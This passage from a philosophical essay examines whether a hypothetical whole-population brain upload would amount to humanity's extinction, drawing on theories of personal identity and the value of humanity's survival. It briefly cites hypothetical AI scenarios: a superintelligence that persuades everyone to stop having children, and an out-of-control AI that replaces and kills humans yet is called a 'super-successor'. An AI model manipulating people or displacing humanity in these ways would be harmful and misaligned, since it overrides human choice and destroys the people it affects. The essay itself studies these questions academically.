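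How much this changes the verdict depends on the theory of value. Suppose the scan kills all eight billion people, each of whom would otherwise have had forty more good years, or 320 billion years altogether. The whole future would have contained ten thousand trillion good years, and the uploads and their successors live almost all of them equally well. Even if the 320 billion years count as a complete loss, with no credit for the uploads living them instead, the loss is about 0.003 per cent of the total. That is a terrible number of deaths, but on Greaves's formula it is nowhere near an existential catastrophe.

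Suppose instead that only the welfare of people already alive counts. The 320 billion years are then the whole value of the future. The scan destroyed all of that value if Ana and the others died, just as immediate extinction would have, and none of it if they survived and kept their good years. A follower of Parfit could hold that the uploads gave people what matters in survival even if they died, and so count little or no loss in either case. All three evaluators can use Greaves's definition unchanged.

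## How the deaths of persons bear on the survival of humanity

Nearly everyone now alive will be dead within about 120 years, but nobody calls that an existential catastrophe. Their children will have taken over long before then, and humanity will have survived, as an orchestra can outlast all its founding members. So even if the animalist is right that nobody survived the scan, it doesn't follow that humanity ended that morning.

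The ordinary turnover of generations differs from the scan, though. People ordinarily die a few at a time, many in old age, whereas everybody went through the scanner at once. Their replacements are human beings who learn their languages, continue their work and look after their graves. If Ana died, her death was part of a mass death, which is terrible whatever comes afterwards. Her fate may also affect whether the minds in the data centre belong to humanity and whether they preserve what made humanity worth keeping.

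### Mass death

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) distinguishes Going Extinct, the process or event by which humanity dies out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. The difference is like that between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death but feel nothing about no longer existing, or dread both. Nearly everyone agrees that human extinction would be bad at least to the extent that Going Extinct involves suffering or involuntary early death. People disagree about whether anything else about it would be bad.

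On equivalence views, human extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. An extinction that killed eight billion people would be the worst possible catastrophe because it would have the highest possible death toll, and the end of humanity would not make it any worse. Torres imagines a superintelligent AI that uses good arguments to persuade everyone not to have children, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Equivalence theorists, who include Torres with some qualifications, would presumably not object, because nobody suffered or died early.

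An equivalence theorist's verdict on the scan therefore depends on whether Ana and everyone else survived it. If they all died, the scan was about as bad as an event can be. The happiness of the uploads doesn't make up for it, at least for those who think that creating happy beings is morally neutral. If everyone survived, and the scan involved no pain or coercion, nothing bad happened, even though the species is gone. Followers of the Greek philosopher Epicurus deny that death harms the person who dies, so a painless scan that nobody saw coming would trouble them no more if it killed Ana than if she survived.

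People's beliefs about identity could also change how much they suffer, whether or not those beliefs are true. Torres argues that a catastrophe that is ending humanity might cause a special kind of despair, because "it's not the end of the world" would no longer be any comfort. People queuing for the scanner would feel little of this despair if they expected to wake up in the data centre, though an animalist among them might feel all of it.

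On further-loss views, Being Extinct is bad in its own right. Parfit held that the difference between killing 99 per cent of humanity and killing everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and killing 99 per cent. Writers in this tradition list losses such as happy future lives, science, art, and the only beings we know of who act for moral reasons. The philosopher Günther Anders added that extinction would give everyone in the past a "second death", because nobody would remember them. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Such a refusal would cause all these losses without killing anyone.

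Few of these losses occur in Ana's world, even if she died. The uploads remember the dead and continue their science and art, and if the uploads are conscious, they also have happy lives. For a further-loss theorist, the same good future follows whether the scan killed people or transferred them. To identify a lasting loss beyond the deaths themselves, the theorist would have to name something that only human beings can provide.

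Pro-extinctionists hold that Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist. Most condemn killing. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children. How pro-extinctionists would judge the uploads depends on why they object to human existence. Benatar objects that existence always includes some pain, while those who never exist are not deprived of anything. His objection applies to any being that can suffer, so uploads who flourish but are sometimes unhappy would take away most of the improvement he hoped for. Someone who objects to the damage humans do to other species might welcome the scan's aftermath, as long as the data centres did less damage than the eight billion bodies had.

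| View | If everyone died in the scan | If everyone survived it |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | As bad as the deaths and suffering | Not bad, if it involved no suffering or coercion |
| Further-loss | As bad as the deaths and suffering, plus the loss of anything valuable the uploads don't continue | Bad only if it involved suffering or coercion, or if the uploads don't continue something valuable |
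| Pro-extinctionist | The deaths were bad; the aftermath is better only if the uploads lack what made human existence bad | The same verdict on the aftermath, without the deaths |

### Who counts as one of us

These verdicts treat the uploads as successors but leave open whether they are also part of humanity. Torres quotes Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, who use "human" for both *Homo sapiens* and any descendants of "at least comparable moral status", including non-biological ones. Torres points out that, on this usage, if an AI with that status counted as our descendant and killed every member of *Homo sapiens*, humanity would have survived, so the killing would be more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone.

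Sauchelli approaches membership through the question "What are we?" The reasoning has four steps:

1. In debates about existential risk from AI, "humanity", "we" and "us" refer to the same things.
2. We care about humanity's survival at least partly because it is our own.
3. Which things can be among "us" depends on what kind of thing each of us is.
4. A theory of what we are therefore helps to determine which events would be our extinction.

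It is hard to define "us" broadly enough to include our evolutionary descendants but narrowly enough to exclude a dangerous AI. Suppose that environmental damage changes our descendants so much that biologists rightly call them a new species, but they still speak some of our languages, enjoy our music and improve on our technology. Many people would say that we had continued in a new form. Sauchelli therefore defines a property, H, which a being has if it is a member of *Homo sapiens* or a biological organism of another kind that is properly related to *Homo sapiens*. That relation could combine ancestry with the traits we regard as crucial, and it could include being our cultural successor.

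H includes the new species and excludes any AI that isn't an organism, which seems to be what writers on existential risk want. But it fits badly with most psychological accounts, on which Ana could lose H by uploading and still exist. A definition based on H could therefore count us as extinct while all of us still existed. Sauchelli concludes that transhumanists who expect to survive as uploads must give up either that expectation or any definition based on H.

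Some psychological accounts can avoid the conflict. If the laws of nature allow minds like ours only in biological nervous systems, then everything that could be one of us would have such a nervous system, and a version of H modified to mention nervous systems would pick out the right beings. But the nervous system would matter only indirectly, because nothing else could support the mind.

Animalists need a different solution, because if each of us is essentially a member of *Homo sapiens*, the new species can't include any of us. Sauchelli suggests they could instead say that to be one of us is to be a living organism of any species properly related to *Homo sapiens*. This view, H-animalism, defines what we most fundamentally are by an open-ended list of species joined by "or", which is odd. It also implies something that many people who worry about extinction would reject. Suppose the environment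 deteriorates and people can survive only by gradually replacing everything below the upper brain with artificial parts. Later they grow new biological bodies. Sauchelli argues that the H-animalist has to say we went extinct, because too little of the original organisms' organization survived the procedure. The "new animalists", who think an organism can survive as a living brain, could dispute this.

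Sauchelli also argues that if we persist only as long as our memories remain connected, as some psychological accounts hold, then anything that broke those connections everywhere would be an existential risk, along with asteroids and pandemics. Suppose a pulse erased everyone's memories overnight but left their bodies and their ability to learn intact. An animalist would say that all eight billion people had survived with amnesia, whereas a psychological account that makes memory essential implies that they had died and been replaced by new people.

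It is much less clear that humanity would have ended. The new people can form memories and plans of their own, so if "us" refers to a kind of being, eight billion of us remain. If it refers to the individuals who existed before the pulse, they are all gone, but they would have been gone within 120 years anyway. In a footnote, Sauchelli treats "us" as the sum of the individuals rather than as a structured social object, which makes the two readings easy to confuse. A single memory wipe would be a mass death on this account, and extinction might follow if nobody remembered how to farm. The pulse would end the kind immediately only if it also destroyed the ability to form lasting memories.

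Whether an AI could be one of us also depends on the account. Animalism and H-animalism rule out any non-biological AI. On a psychological account that requires consciousness, an AI could be one of us if it were conscious and had the right continuity between its mental states. Functionalists, who think that mental states are defined by what they do rather than what they are made of, can allow that a computer could meet these conditions. Those who think that consciousness needs living tissue would admit only an AI built from the right biological material. Sauchelli is unconvinced that digital systems can have our kind of consciousness and so doubts that any present AI qualifies, but adds that an AI could deserve moral consideration without being one of us, as some animals do.

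For humanity to survive, though, the survivors must be connected to us as well as being the same kind of thing as us. Greaves's unrelated alien civilization might consist of conscious minds just like ours, but its survival wouldn't be our survival. H includes a connection because it requires organisms to be properly related to *Homo sapiens*, and a psychological account needs an equivalent requirement.

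Humanity normally continues through descent, which doesn't require personal continuity, since nobody is psychologically continuous with their grandchildren. But descent alone is not enough. If our distant descendants evolved into something like limpets, with no thoughts or feelings, few people would say that we had survived. A reasonable requirement is descent together with enough similarity in nature, which gives personal identity a smaller role than one might expect. If Ana survived the scan, she is her own link to the people who lived before it. Even if she died, the mind that remembers her life could still be her descendant, in something like the way a child is.

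Whether AI successors could count as humanity's descendants has become a practical question in recent writing. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, propose that a humanity facing slow and unavoidable extinction should build humanoid robots that learn to imitate our most important characteristics. They think these heirs should be at least sentient or rational. They also consider an out-of-control superintelligence that replaces us first, and suggest that it could be a "super-successor", because humans created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and had descendants of his own. Torres objects to the idea of designing successors, calling it "digital eugenics", a phrase taken from the physicist Max Tegmark.

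The comparison with Cain seems to work in one respect, since a murderer still belongs to his family. How a successor came to power matters to how bad our deaths were, but much less to whether it descends from us. But it is doubtful that training alone gives a machine enough of our nature to count as a descendant, just as a parrot raised by a family may pick up its phrases without becoming one of the children.

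### What makes humanity worth preserving

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that humanity should make way for artificial successors because they might be an improvement on it, even though they would not be human. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the last until there were none. Nobody would upload, and everyone now alive would die in the usual way, so animalists and followers of Parfit would not disagree about who survives. Any objection to the proposal would therefore have to rest on something other than killing.

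Shiller assumes that we will be able to build minds that resemble ours in every morally relevant way, including consciousness and the ability to love, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out our cruelty, unreasonable desires and ageing bodies. He also holds that if we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations with comparatively little sacrifice, we should do so, even if this changes who will exist. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and he thinks they would support better lives if we used them for artificial beings. He concludes that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent thing". He doesn't claim that we are obliged to do this, and he allows that people may have a right to go on having human children.

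Shiller's defence of the principle starts from climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to enrich ourselves by ruining the climate for later generations. Yet under a different policy, different people would have met and had children, so the people who suffer would owe their existence to our choice. If it is still wrong to choose a future with worse lives, Shiller sees no good reason to deny that we should choose one with better lives when we would sacrifice little by doing so.

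To those who would rather improve human beings, he replies that our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair, and that improved humans would still need farmland. If imperfections give life some of its depth, he says, we could build the valuable ones into our successors, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. And if the human species adds to the diversity of the world, a few small communities could keep it going. This last reply shows how little a simple species definition can protect, because *Homo sapiens* would survive and nothing would count as extinction, even though the population had fallen from billions to perhaps thousands and other beings had everything else.

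The climate example varies which people will exist, but all of them are human, so it leaves room for a different objection. Someone could think it makes no difference which babies are born next century and still care very much that they are human. Shiller expects this reaction and compares it to bias in favour of one's own race or sex.

In his 2006 essay *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams rejected the comparison between favoring humans and racism or sexism. He thought that the universe has no point of view, so we can judge only by our own values, and by those values the fact that someone is human is already a reason to help them. Racists and sexists usually feel that they need a further reason, such as a claim about other people's intelligence, and that claim turns out to be false. Williams imagined benevolent and well-informed aliens who conclude that the world would be better without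 us. He thought that even if we found no fault in their reasoning, we could still ask which side we were on.

This is a good reply to the charge that caring about humanity must rest on a mistake. It is less helpful for deciding who is on our side, because it gives someone who feels kinship with an upload, as Ana's sister may, no reason to exclude uploads for not being biological. Loyalty can also justify too much, since people have defended some very bad causes by saying "he's one of ours".

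Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, gives a reason to prevent extinction that doesn't depend on whether Ana survived. He argues that humanity has final value, meaning value for its own sake, and that the appropriate response to that value is to try to sustain humanity. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, explains that on this view humanity is valuable in the way that great works of art, cultures and natural wonders are. If a museum burned a Vermeer and replaced it with a better painting, visitors would still have something to mourn. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, contrast Frick's view with accounts based on harm to existing people. On his view, they explain, extinction would be wrong because of what it meant for humanity as a whole, not for any individual.

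Whether humanity survives does depend on what humanity is, and Finneron-Burns notes that Frick gives no positive account of what its survival consists in. Frick's own example of generations that know nothing of their predecessors makes the matter harder to settle. Their situation is like that of people after the memory-wiping pulse, repeated every generation, whereas the scan breaks the biological line and keeps the memories. If Frick is right that the disconnected generations would have lost much of their humanity, an unbroken biological line doesn't preserve everything valuable about humanity. It doesn't follow that memories and culture would do so without the biology.

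Fanciullo has a more general objection to giving humanity value beyond the welfare of its members. The objection starts with an endless future in which every life is just barely not worth living. The lives are then improved one at a time until every life is just barely worth living. If only welfare counts, this future becomes better than extinction when total welfare becomes positive. If humanity's existence has value of its own, the future could become better than extinction earlier, while the lives are still bad on the whole. People would then have a reason to continue a future of mostly bad lives for humanity's sake. Fanciullo thinks any restriction that counts humanity's value only when the lives are good enough would be arbitrary.

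Frick could reply that the restriction comes from the thing he values. He thinks we have reason to want a humanity that survives in a flourishing state, not one that "grimly soldiers on". But a related problem remains when the alternative to humanity is a population of happier successors. Humanity's own value might justify keeping humans if the successors' lives would be 1 per cent better than ours, but it is harder to be sure if their lives would be a thousand times better. Knowing only that humanity has final value, we can't tell whether, or at what point, better lives would outweigh it.

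### Unfinished business

Another reason to want humanity to continue is that it has unfinished projects. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, distinguishes projects that we can only keep going from projects that we can complete. Art has no obvious point of completion, so extinction would stop it without leaving it incomplete. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, and humanity can get closer to that goal or even reach it. Knutzen calls the value of doing so progress-value, and argues that it makes a future more meaningful even when it makes nobody better off.

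Knutzen's model is a relay race that lasts several lifetimes. Only one runner crosses the finish line, but the whole team wins, including the runners who died along the way. The value doesn't depend on which people take part, as long as "some future human beings carry the baton". So it doesn't matter to his argument whether Ana herself survives to carry it.

It is less clear whether those who finish the work have to be human. A complete theory of nature would be just as complete if an upload or an AI finished it. Such successors are enough if it only matters that somebody completes the work. But if earlier scientists must share in the achievement, the successors have to belong to the same group as them, which again raises the question of who counts as a member. Knutzen gives some support to both readings. He says that people gain a share in a collective achievement by taking part in it, but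 he also warns against making too much of our own contribution, which would be "strangely narcissistic" when thinking about humanity's future.

Replying to Knutzen in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) asks what follows if a meaningful future is like a meaningful life. He uses the philosopher Susan Wolf's account, on which meaning comes from actively engaging in worthwhile projects one cares about. Knutzen's reasons for humanity to continue would no longer apply once science was finished, but Masny points out that people can also find meaning in making art or treating one another decently, which are never finished. Knutzen must also say that if humanity had never started any worthwhile projects, its extinction would have left nothing undone. Masny thinks humanity would still have had a reason to continue in that case, because it could have started some.

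Knutzen and Masny also disagree about how much duration matters. Knutzen criticizes welfare-based views for treating a huge population that lasts one generation as no worse than a smaller one spread over many generations. Masny imagines billions of people completing science in fifty years, and the same number doing so with the same effort over five thousand. He thinks the two futures are equally meaningful, other things being equal. His reasons therefore resemble welfare-based ones, because on both accounts extinction destroys an opportunity for something good.

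Knutzen's and Masny's views have different implications for successors, though neither of them discusses this. On Knutzen's view, successors have to continue what humanity began, because that is where the value lies. On Masny's, a population that knew nothing about us could have an equally meaningful future by starting worthwhile projects of its own, although this would make their history meaningful, not ours. An AI without experiences is a harder case. It might complete our science, but if it couldn't care about the work, its part would not be meaningful in Wolf's sense.

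In another paper, which Fanciullo summarizes, Beard and Kaczmarek defend a backward-looking reason. People in the past made grave sacrifices for future generations and for the long-term future of our species, and those sacrifices are worthwhile only if future generations exist and have lives worth living. Uploads who had good lives and remembered the sacrifices might fulfill the aim of providing for future generations. Whether they would also fulfill the aim of giving our species a long-term future depends on what the people who made the sacrifices would have accepted, and most of them never imagined the choice.

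### Survival as a matter of degree

Parfit often compared persons with nations. Nations exist, but a nation isn't something separate from its citizens, its territory and the ways the citizens live together. If half the citizens leave and the rest adopt a new constitution, there may be no answer to whether it is the same nation, as with a club that disbands and later re-forms. Many readers find this hard to accept about themselves, but it is much easier to accept about humanity.

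On this comparison, humanity's survival could consist in several things that usually go together, as a nation's does. They can separate in unusual futures:

| Future | Living human organisms | Psychological continuity with people now alive | Inherited culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generations, 120 years from now | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frick's disconnected generations | Yes | No | No |
| After one worldwide loss of memory | Yes | No | Partly, in books and buildings |
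| The scan | No | Yes, if scanning is the right kind of cause | Yes |
| Artificial children raised by humans | No | No | Yes |

Even in the most ordinary future, later generations aren't psychologically continuous with earlier ones, so humanity can survive without that continuity. But because the scan preserves it, humanity might survive more fully through the scan than in a world of artificial children. Somebody who accepts the comparison could say that humanity partly survived the scan, meaning that some of these things continued and others didn't. If everyone agrees on what continued, arguing about whether what remains is "really" humanity may be like arguing about whether a nation with a new constitution is still the same nation.

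How fully humanity survives is separate from how good the outcome is or how many people die. For example, East Germany ceased to exist as a state when it joined West Germany in 1990, but its roughly sixteen million citizens went on with their lives. An invader could also kill most of a country's people and leave its name, borders and laws in place.

The comparison also doesn't require Parfit's view of persons. Someone who holds the further-fact view can still think of humanity as Parfit thought of nations, because few people believe humanity has a soul of its own. They would then hold that Ana either lived or died that morning, with nothing in between, but that humanity partly survived.

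## Judging a future in which everyone uploads

The scan described so far destroyed Ana's brain and produced one digital mind. Engineers might instead scan her brain without harming her, so that she goes home while a mind with her memories wakes in the data centre. Or they might destroy her brain and load the scan onto two computers, or a thousand. Scanning everyone harmlessly would leave eight billion human beings and eight billion uploads, while destroying everyone's brain and loading each scan onto a thousand computers would leave eight trillion uploads and no human beings. The accounts of identity differ on which of these procedures would kill people, and some of their implications are the opposite of what one would expect.

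Nobody can yet upload a human being. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) says that no method has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once in enough detail to show each one firing. Its web version gives about one cubic millimetre as the largest piece of human brain mapped synapse by synapse. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a simulated fruit fly with about 140,000 neurons, but the model largely lacks learning, and pre-trained controllers move the body. Mapping a brain synapse by synapse currently requires slicing up a dead one, so uploads made with today's methods would be destructive.

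A machine could also imitate Ana without copying her mind. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an emulation if it reproduces the causes at work inside a brain, and a simulation if it only matches the brain's output. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. A data centre full of diary models might convince visitors, but it would lack most of the connections that make up psychological continuity. Lifelike behaviour is weak evidence of a faithful copy. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that a network based on a worm's wiring can also drive a digital fly's body. The rest of this discussion assumes true emulations and, until its last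 part, that they are conscious.

### Olson's double upload

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits, mostly assume that a person could move into a computer, because the mind there would be psychologically continuous with that person. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson grants for the sake of argument that a computer could support a conscious person, and asks whether that person could be someone who used to be made of flesh.

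Olson starts from the double upload, in which a technician loads Ana's scan onto two machines. Neither of the resulting minds, Left and Right, can be Ana, since they have an equal claim to be her and one person can't be two. If the technician had loaded only Left, everything that happens between Ana's brain and Left would have been the same. Olson concludes that if the procedure can't move her into Left when Right exists, it can hardly do so when Right doesn't.

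The no-branching clause in Parfit's criterion blocks that last step, because it lets Ana survive one upload but not two. Olson objects that this is arbitrary. Loading Right has no effect on Left, so it is hard to see how it could destroy Ana. The only answer seems to be that her survival would have led to a contradiction, and he doubts that the laws of logic alone can explain why she doesn't survive.

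The clause has a worse consequence when the scan is harmless. Ana lies down in something like an MRI machine. A woman gets up and goes home, and a mind with Ana's memories wakes in the data centre. Both are psychologically continuous with Ana, so the clause implies that neither is Ana and that she has ceased to exist. The woman who went home would be a new person with false memories of a whole life. Olson adds that Martians might be secretly scanning him as he writes, in which case he could cease to exist mid-sentence and nobody, including his replacement, would notice.

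The clause gives very odd results when applied to a whole population. If eight billion people had a harmless scan one day, everyone who had been alive that morning would be gone by the afternoon, though the streets would look the same. A destructive scan would kill no one, although it would leave eight billion corpses. Keeping the bodies alive as a precaution would therefore end the lives it was meant to protect.

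Olson agrees that if a scan leaves Ana's brain intact, it seems right to say that she stays with her brain and the upload is somebody new, but he asks what could make this true. The person with the original brain has Ana's matter and the upload doesn't. Yet anyone who thinks Ana could survive a destructive scan already accepts that she can exist without that matter, so it is strange for matter to determine which one is Ana just because the scan spared her brain.

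These problems arise only for people who think uploading can work. On the Narrow version of the psychological account, continuity must have its normal cause, and a file transfer is not the normal cause. The upload is therefore not a candidate for being Ana, so she survives the harmless scan as the woman at home and dies in the destructive one. Most people would say the same before reading any philosophy.

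### Two societies and one philosopher

Olson's other problem concerns the difference between a person and a replica. Suppose that someone scanned Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain in detail shortly before he died in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society wants to ask him decades of accumulated questions but feels that he has suffered enough for philosophy, so it decides to make a replica and question that instead. The Austrian society wants to bring back Wittgenstein himself to attract foreign visitors. Both have the scan. The two societies should have to do different things to get what they want, but both would load the scan onto a computer and start it.

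If uploading moves people, then bringing Wittgenstein back is no different from creating someone exactly like him. Olson considers this absurd, because an original and its replica are always two things, like the Rosetta Stone and a perfect modern copy. Likewise, in Ana's world, a team that meant to rescue eight billion people would build the same scanners and run the same files as a team that meant to replace them with similar successors.

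Someone who shares Parfit's view of persons could accept all of this. For Parfit, once we know everything about the continuities, whether to call the result Wittgenstein or a replica is a question about words. Olson finds that those who think, like David Lewis, that people have temporal parts can give a similar answer. They can say that the Austrian computer contains the latest stage of two overlapping beings, one born in 1889 and one that began when the machine was switched on, and that which of them counts as a person depends on how we use "person". Either answer removes the puzzle, but the transhumanist wanted uploading to rescue people in a sense that doesn't depend on how we use words.

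### Letting Ana continue more than once

Perhaps more than one later person can be Ana. Wiley (2023) defends this view, called branching identity, in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, as Michael Cerullo did before him. On this view, a harmless scan divides one person into two, much as a cell divides, and neither of them is the original or the copy.

Wiley thinks the usual way of telling the story begs the question. People say, "You would stay in your body, and a copy would wake up somewhere else," but calling the person in the body "you" already assumes that she is Ana and the upload isn't. He also doesn't think experience favours the body. Engineers could give the upload a virtual room that looks like the scanning room, and put a virtual reality headset on the woman in the scanner. It would then seem to her that she had jumped to a new place, and to the upload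 that it had stayed put. Identity can't depend on an unbroken stream of consciousness either, because some patients have been revived after their bodies cooled to below 14°C. Neurons stop working at about 21°C, so Wiley infers that in one such case none fired for an hour, yet nobody thinks the doctors revived a different woman.

To avoid Olson's contradiction, Wiley gives up the idea that personal identity is identity in the logician's sense. He treats it as a relation that runs only from later people to earlier ones. On this view, Left and Right were both Ana, but "Which of them will Ana become?" is a badly formed question. The view is consistent, but someone waiting to be scanned is asking that very question. Wiley advises her to ask instead how the later people will feel about her, and says she has succeeded if any of them feels they survived as her. But a person can feel that way mistakenly,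 like a man who sincerely believes he is Napoleon. Wiley also requires the later person to have the right memories, which brings back the question of whether a scanner can transmit genuine memories or only produce convincing ones.

Weir raises a further problem for the view that Left and Right are both literally Ana. Left may be listening to music while Right is asleep, so the same person would be both awake and asleep. A defender of the view has to either deny that identical things share all their properties or say that a person is a universal, something that can be wholly present in many places, as a colour can.

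Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, takes something like the second option by distinguishing types from tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, there are twenty tokens of one type. According to *“Personal Identity and Uploading”, by Mark Walker*, a forum summary that quotes the paper at length, he answers the argument against branching by saying that Left and Right are different tokens but could be the same type, just as two printed copies of *Hamlet* are the same play. On this view, uploading preserves the type even though it destroys the token.

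To show that people care mostly about the type, Walker imagines that aliens foresee a massive stroke that will destroy much of your memory and intelligence within twelve hours. They can't prevent it, but they can make a replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of the two survives. Most people he has asked would rather the replica survived. But this is a choice between a damaged original and an intact copy, and Walker himself contrasts it with Parfit's traveller, who gives up a healthy body to avoid three weeks in a spaceship. So the example supports uploading the dying much better than uploading everybody.

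In another of Walker's stories, we discover that aliens have replaced our bodies with exact replicas every night throughout history to protect us from radiation. Walker expects that most of us would go on using our driving licences and looking after our children, and would not conclude that we were born this morning. He suggests that people refuse Parfit's machine because they fear the unknown, not because they think survival requires the same body. That is a plausible explanation of the fear, but the people who wake each morning have every reason to decide that nothing terrible happened in the night, and anyone who had died in the replacement could not object.

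The closest continuer theory, associated with the American philosopher Robert Nozick, is an attempt to keep identity strict. It holds that Ana is whichever later person continues her best, provided that person is close enough. If the scan destroys her brain, she is the upload. If it spares her, she is the woman at home, because that woman has Ana's body as well as her memories. Left and Right continue her equally well, so neither is Ana.

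This fits most people's reactions, but it makes a great deal depend on timing. Suppose the computers start one second before the scanner destroys the brains instead of one second after. During that second, everyone's closest continuer is still lying in the scanner and the upload is somebody else. Either the people in the scanners then die, or each upload turns into a different person when someone else's brain is destroyed. It is hard to believe that a one-second difference could decide whether eight billion people died. *Uploads, Faxes, and You* (Goldwater 2021) quotes a similar complaint from the philosopher David Chalmers, who calls it "unacceptably extrinsic" for identity to depend on whether somebody destroys the original afterwards.

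### Books, paintings and faxes

Goldwater argues that uploading can move only information, much as a fax machine sends instructions for printing a second sheet while the original stays where it is. He concludes that a mind can be uploaded only if it is an abstract object, as a novel is.

The scan would preserve everyone if people are like novels and no one if they are like paintings. A novel survives the burning of its manuscript if the book has been printed, but a painting that burns is gone even if someone has made a perfect copy. Goldwater points out that most psychological accounts treat a person as a particular thing, like a painting. The stories that make these accounts attractive tend to move the object that stores the memories, as a brain transplant does, so they don't show that a person would survive if the memories were only copied into a different object.

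This is a serious problem for the ordinary transhumanist, who wants to be a particular person and also to be transferred as a file. Walker and Wiley avoid it because they treat persons as types. Olson, however, doesn't think a type or pattern could be a person. When people rearrange chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs take on a different pattern, but the square pattern doesn't become circular. Patterns never change, whereas people do, as when they fall asleep and wake up. Goldwater, who takes no side on whether minds are abstract, thinks this objection can be answered. Composers revise symphonies, and someone who believes she is an immaterial soul can still say that she runs fast, although strictly her body does the running.

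Even if that answer works, the survival of a type may be worth very little. A novel survives in a locked library that no one visits. If Ana is like a novel, she survives as long as her scan sits on a disk, even if nobody starts the computer, and a vault of eight billion unopened files would preserve everyone. Wiley holds that types exist eternally, whether or not anything instantiates them. If so, no disaster could destroy one. People who want to survive want to go on living, so a defender of type identity needs to require that some computer runs the file.

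### The organism and the life story

Animalism gives much simpler verdicts. The organism stays behind whatever the scanner does, and it dies only if the scan kills it. If everyone goes through the destructive scan, everyone dies, however many uploads there are. If the scan is harmless, nobody dies, and the data centre contains eight billion new people who seem to remember lives that were not theirs. Olson notes that we could not be uploaded if we were brains either, since no computer was once three pounds of soft tissue.

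An animalist who wanted a digital future without any killing could therefore scan everybody harmlessly and let the bodies live out their natural lives. If nobody had any more children, the species would end within about 120 years. But according to the no-branching clause, this procedure would end everyone's life immediately.

The narrative account is circular here, because the upload's life story is true only if the upload is already Ana. The circularity is clearer with the harmless scan, after which two people tell the same story up to the moment of the scan. If only one of them is telling the truth, nothing in the stories shows which, so the difference must come from the body, the brain or some other fact that the narrative was supposed to replace.

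One way to settle whether an upload is the same person is to let other people decide. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human (‘Mind Uploading’)*, argue that personal identity is largely a social construct, and compare uploading with the way Tibetan Buddhists recognize each new Dalai Lama as the reincarnation of the last. On their view, a transfer succeeds only if the upload's relationships continue and people believe it is the same person.

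People would be more likely to accept an upload as the original person if everyone uploaded than if only one person did. If only Ana uploads, sceptical neighbours might refuse to accept the upload as her. If the whole town uploads, her friends and creditors are uploads too, and each has a strong reason to accept her claim, since their own claims rest on the same rule. But their agreement wouldn't show that anyone had survived, because the uploads would agree just as readily if the scan had killed everyone.

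Bamford and Danaher distinguish the third-person question of who inherits someone's roles, rights and debts from the first-person question of whether the same subject of experience continues. They think society shapes the answer to both, though one of them suspects that this leaves something out. The argument is much stronger for the third-person question, because somebody has to own Ana's flat and a society can settle who that is.

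Walker gives a practical reason to count an upload as the same person as the original. In a story quoted in *“Personal Identity and Uploading”, by Mark Walker*, McCoy murders Hatfield and then steps into a machine that destroys his body and builds a replica. If the law ties identity to the body, nobody can punish the replica for the murder, because he didn't exist when it happened. Walker thinks that if the metaphysical arguments were evenly balanced, considerations like this could break the tie. They give courts a good reason to treat uploads as the people they remember being, but they are little help to a woman deciding whether to upload, because the law would serve the same purpose whether or not the process killed her.

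### How can a double success be a failure?

Parfit used branching to argue that identity isn't what matters in survival. With uploads, the argument runs as follows:

1. Uploading Ana to Left alone would be about as good for her as ordinary survival.
2. Loading Right as well changes nothing about Left, or about Left's relation to Ana.
3. So the double upload contains everything that made the single upload worth having.
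4. But after the double upload, nobody is Ana.
5. So what made the single upload worth having was not that Left would be Ana.

"How can a double success be a failure?" Parfit asks, in a line that Weir quotes. If he is right, the odd result about the harmless scan is no longer troubling, because although eight billion people cease to exist, each of them gets everything worth wanting from survival twice over.

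Critics have tried to block this argument. Weir reports that Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes and discovers that they are just six-sided solids with square faces. That person should start to value such solids, not stop loving cubes. Likewise, someone who learns that survival is non-branching continuity should value non-branching continuity, even if this means dreading a second upload. Weir replies that someone might treasure amethyst because it is supposed to prevent drunkenness, and can reasonably treasure it less on learning that it is ordinary quartz with a violet colour. Which comparison fits depends on whether people value survival for what it is or because they believe it involves something deeper, and neither example shows which.

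Mark Johnston suggests, more modestly, that Ana could extend her self-concern to both uploads in such a bizarre case without concluding that identity never matters. This compromise is attractive in most discussions of personal identity, but it is of little use here because such cases would be normal in a world where everyone uploads.

Lewis hoped to make survival and continuity coincide again by saying that two people shared Ana's body all along. Weir repeats Parfit's reply. If somebody later destroys Right's computer, one of the two people dies, yet someone psychologically continuous with that person is still alive as Left. Wanting continuity is therefore still different from wanting to survive, and Lewis conceded the point.

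Olson disputes the first step with a thought experiment in which kidnappers scan him harmlessly, then let him choose whether they torture the man who gets up from the scanner or the mind in the computer. If uploading preserved what matters, he should be indifferent. But he says that even if he were completely selfish, he would far rather they tortured the upload. Many readers will probably feel the same. Olson admits that he isn't very confident and may be wrong about where his interests lie. A follower of Parfit could say that the preference is a habit formed in a world without uploads, where looking after one's own body was always the right policy. Still, the preference counts against the claim that a file transfer is as good as survival. Anyone who rejects that claim can accept the rest of Parfit's argument without concluding anything about uploading.

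### Weir's dilemma

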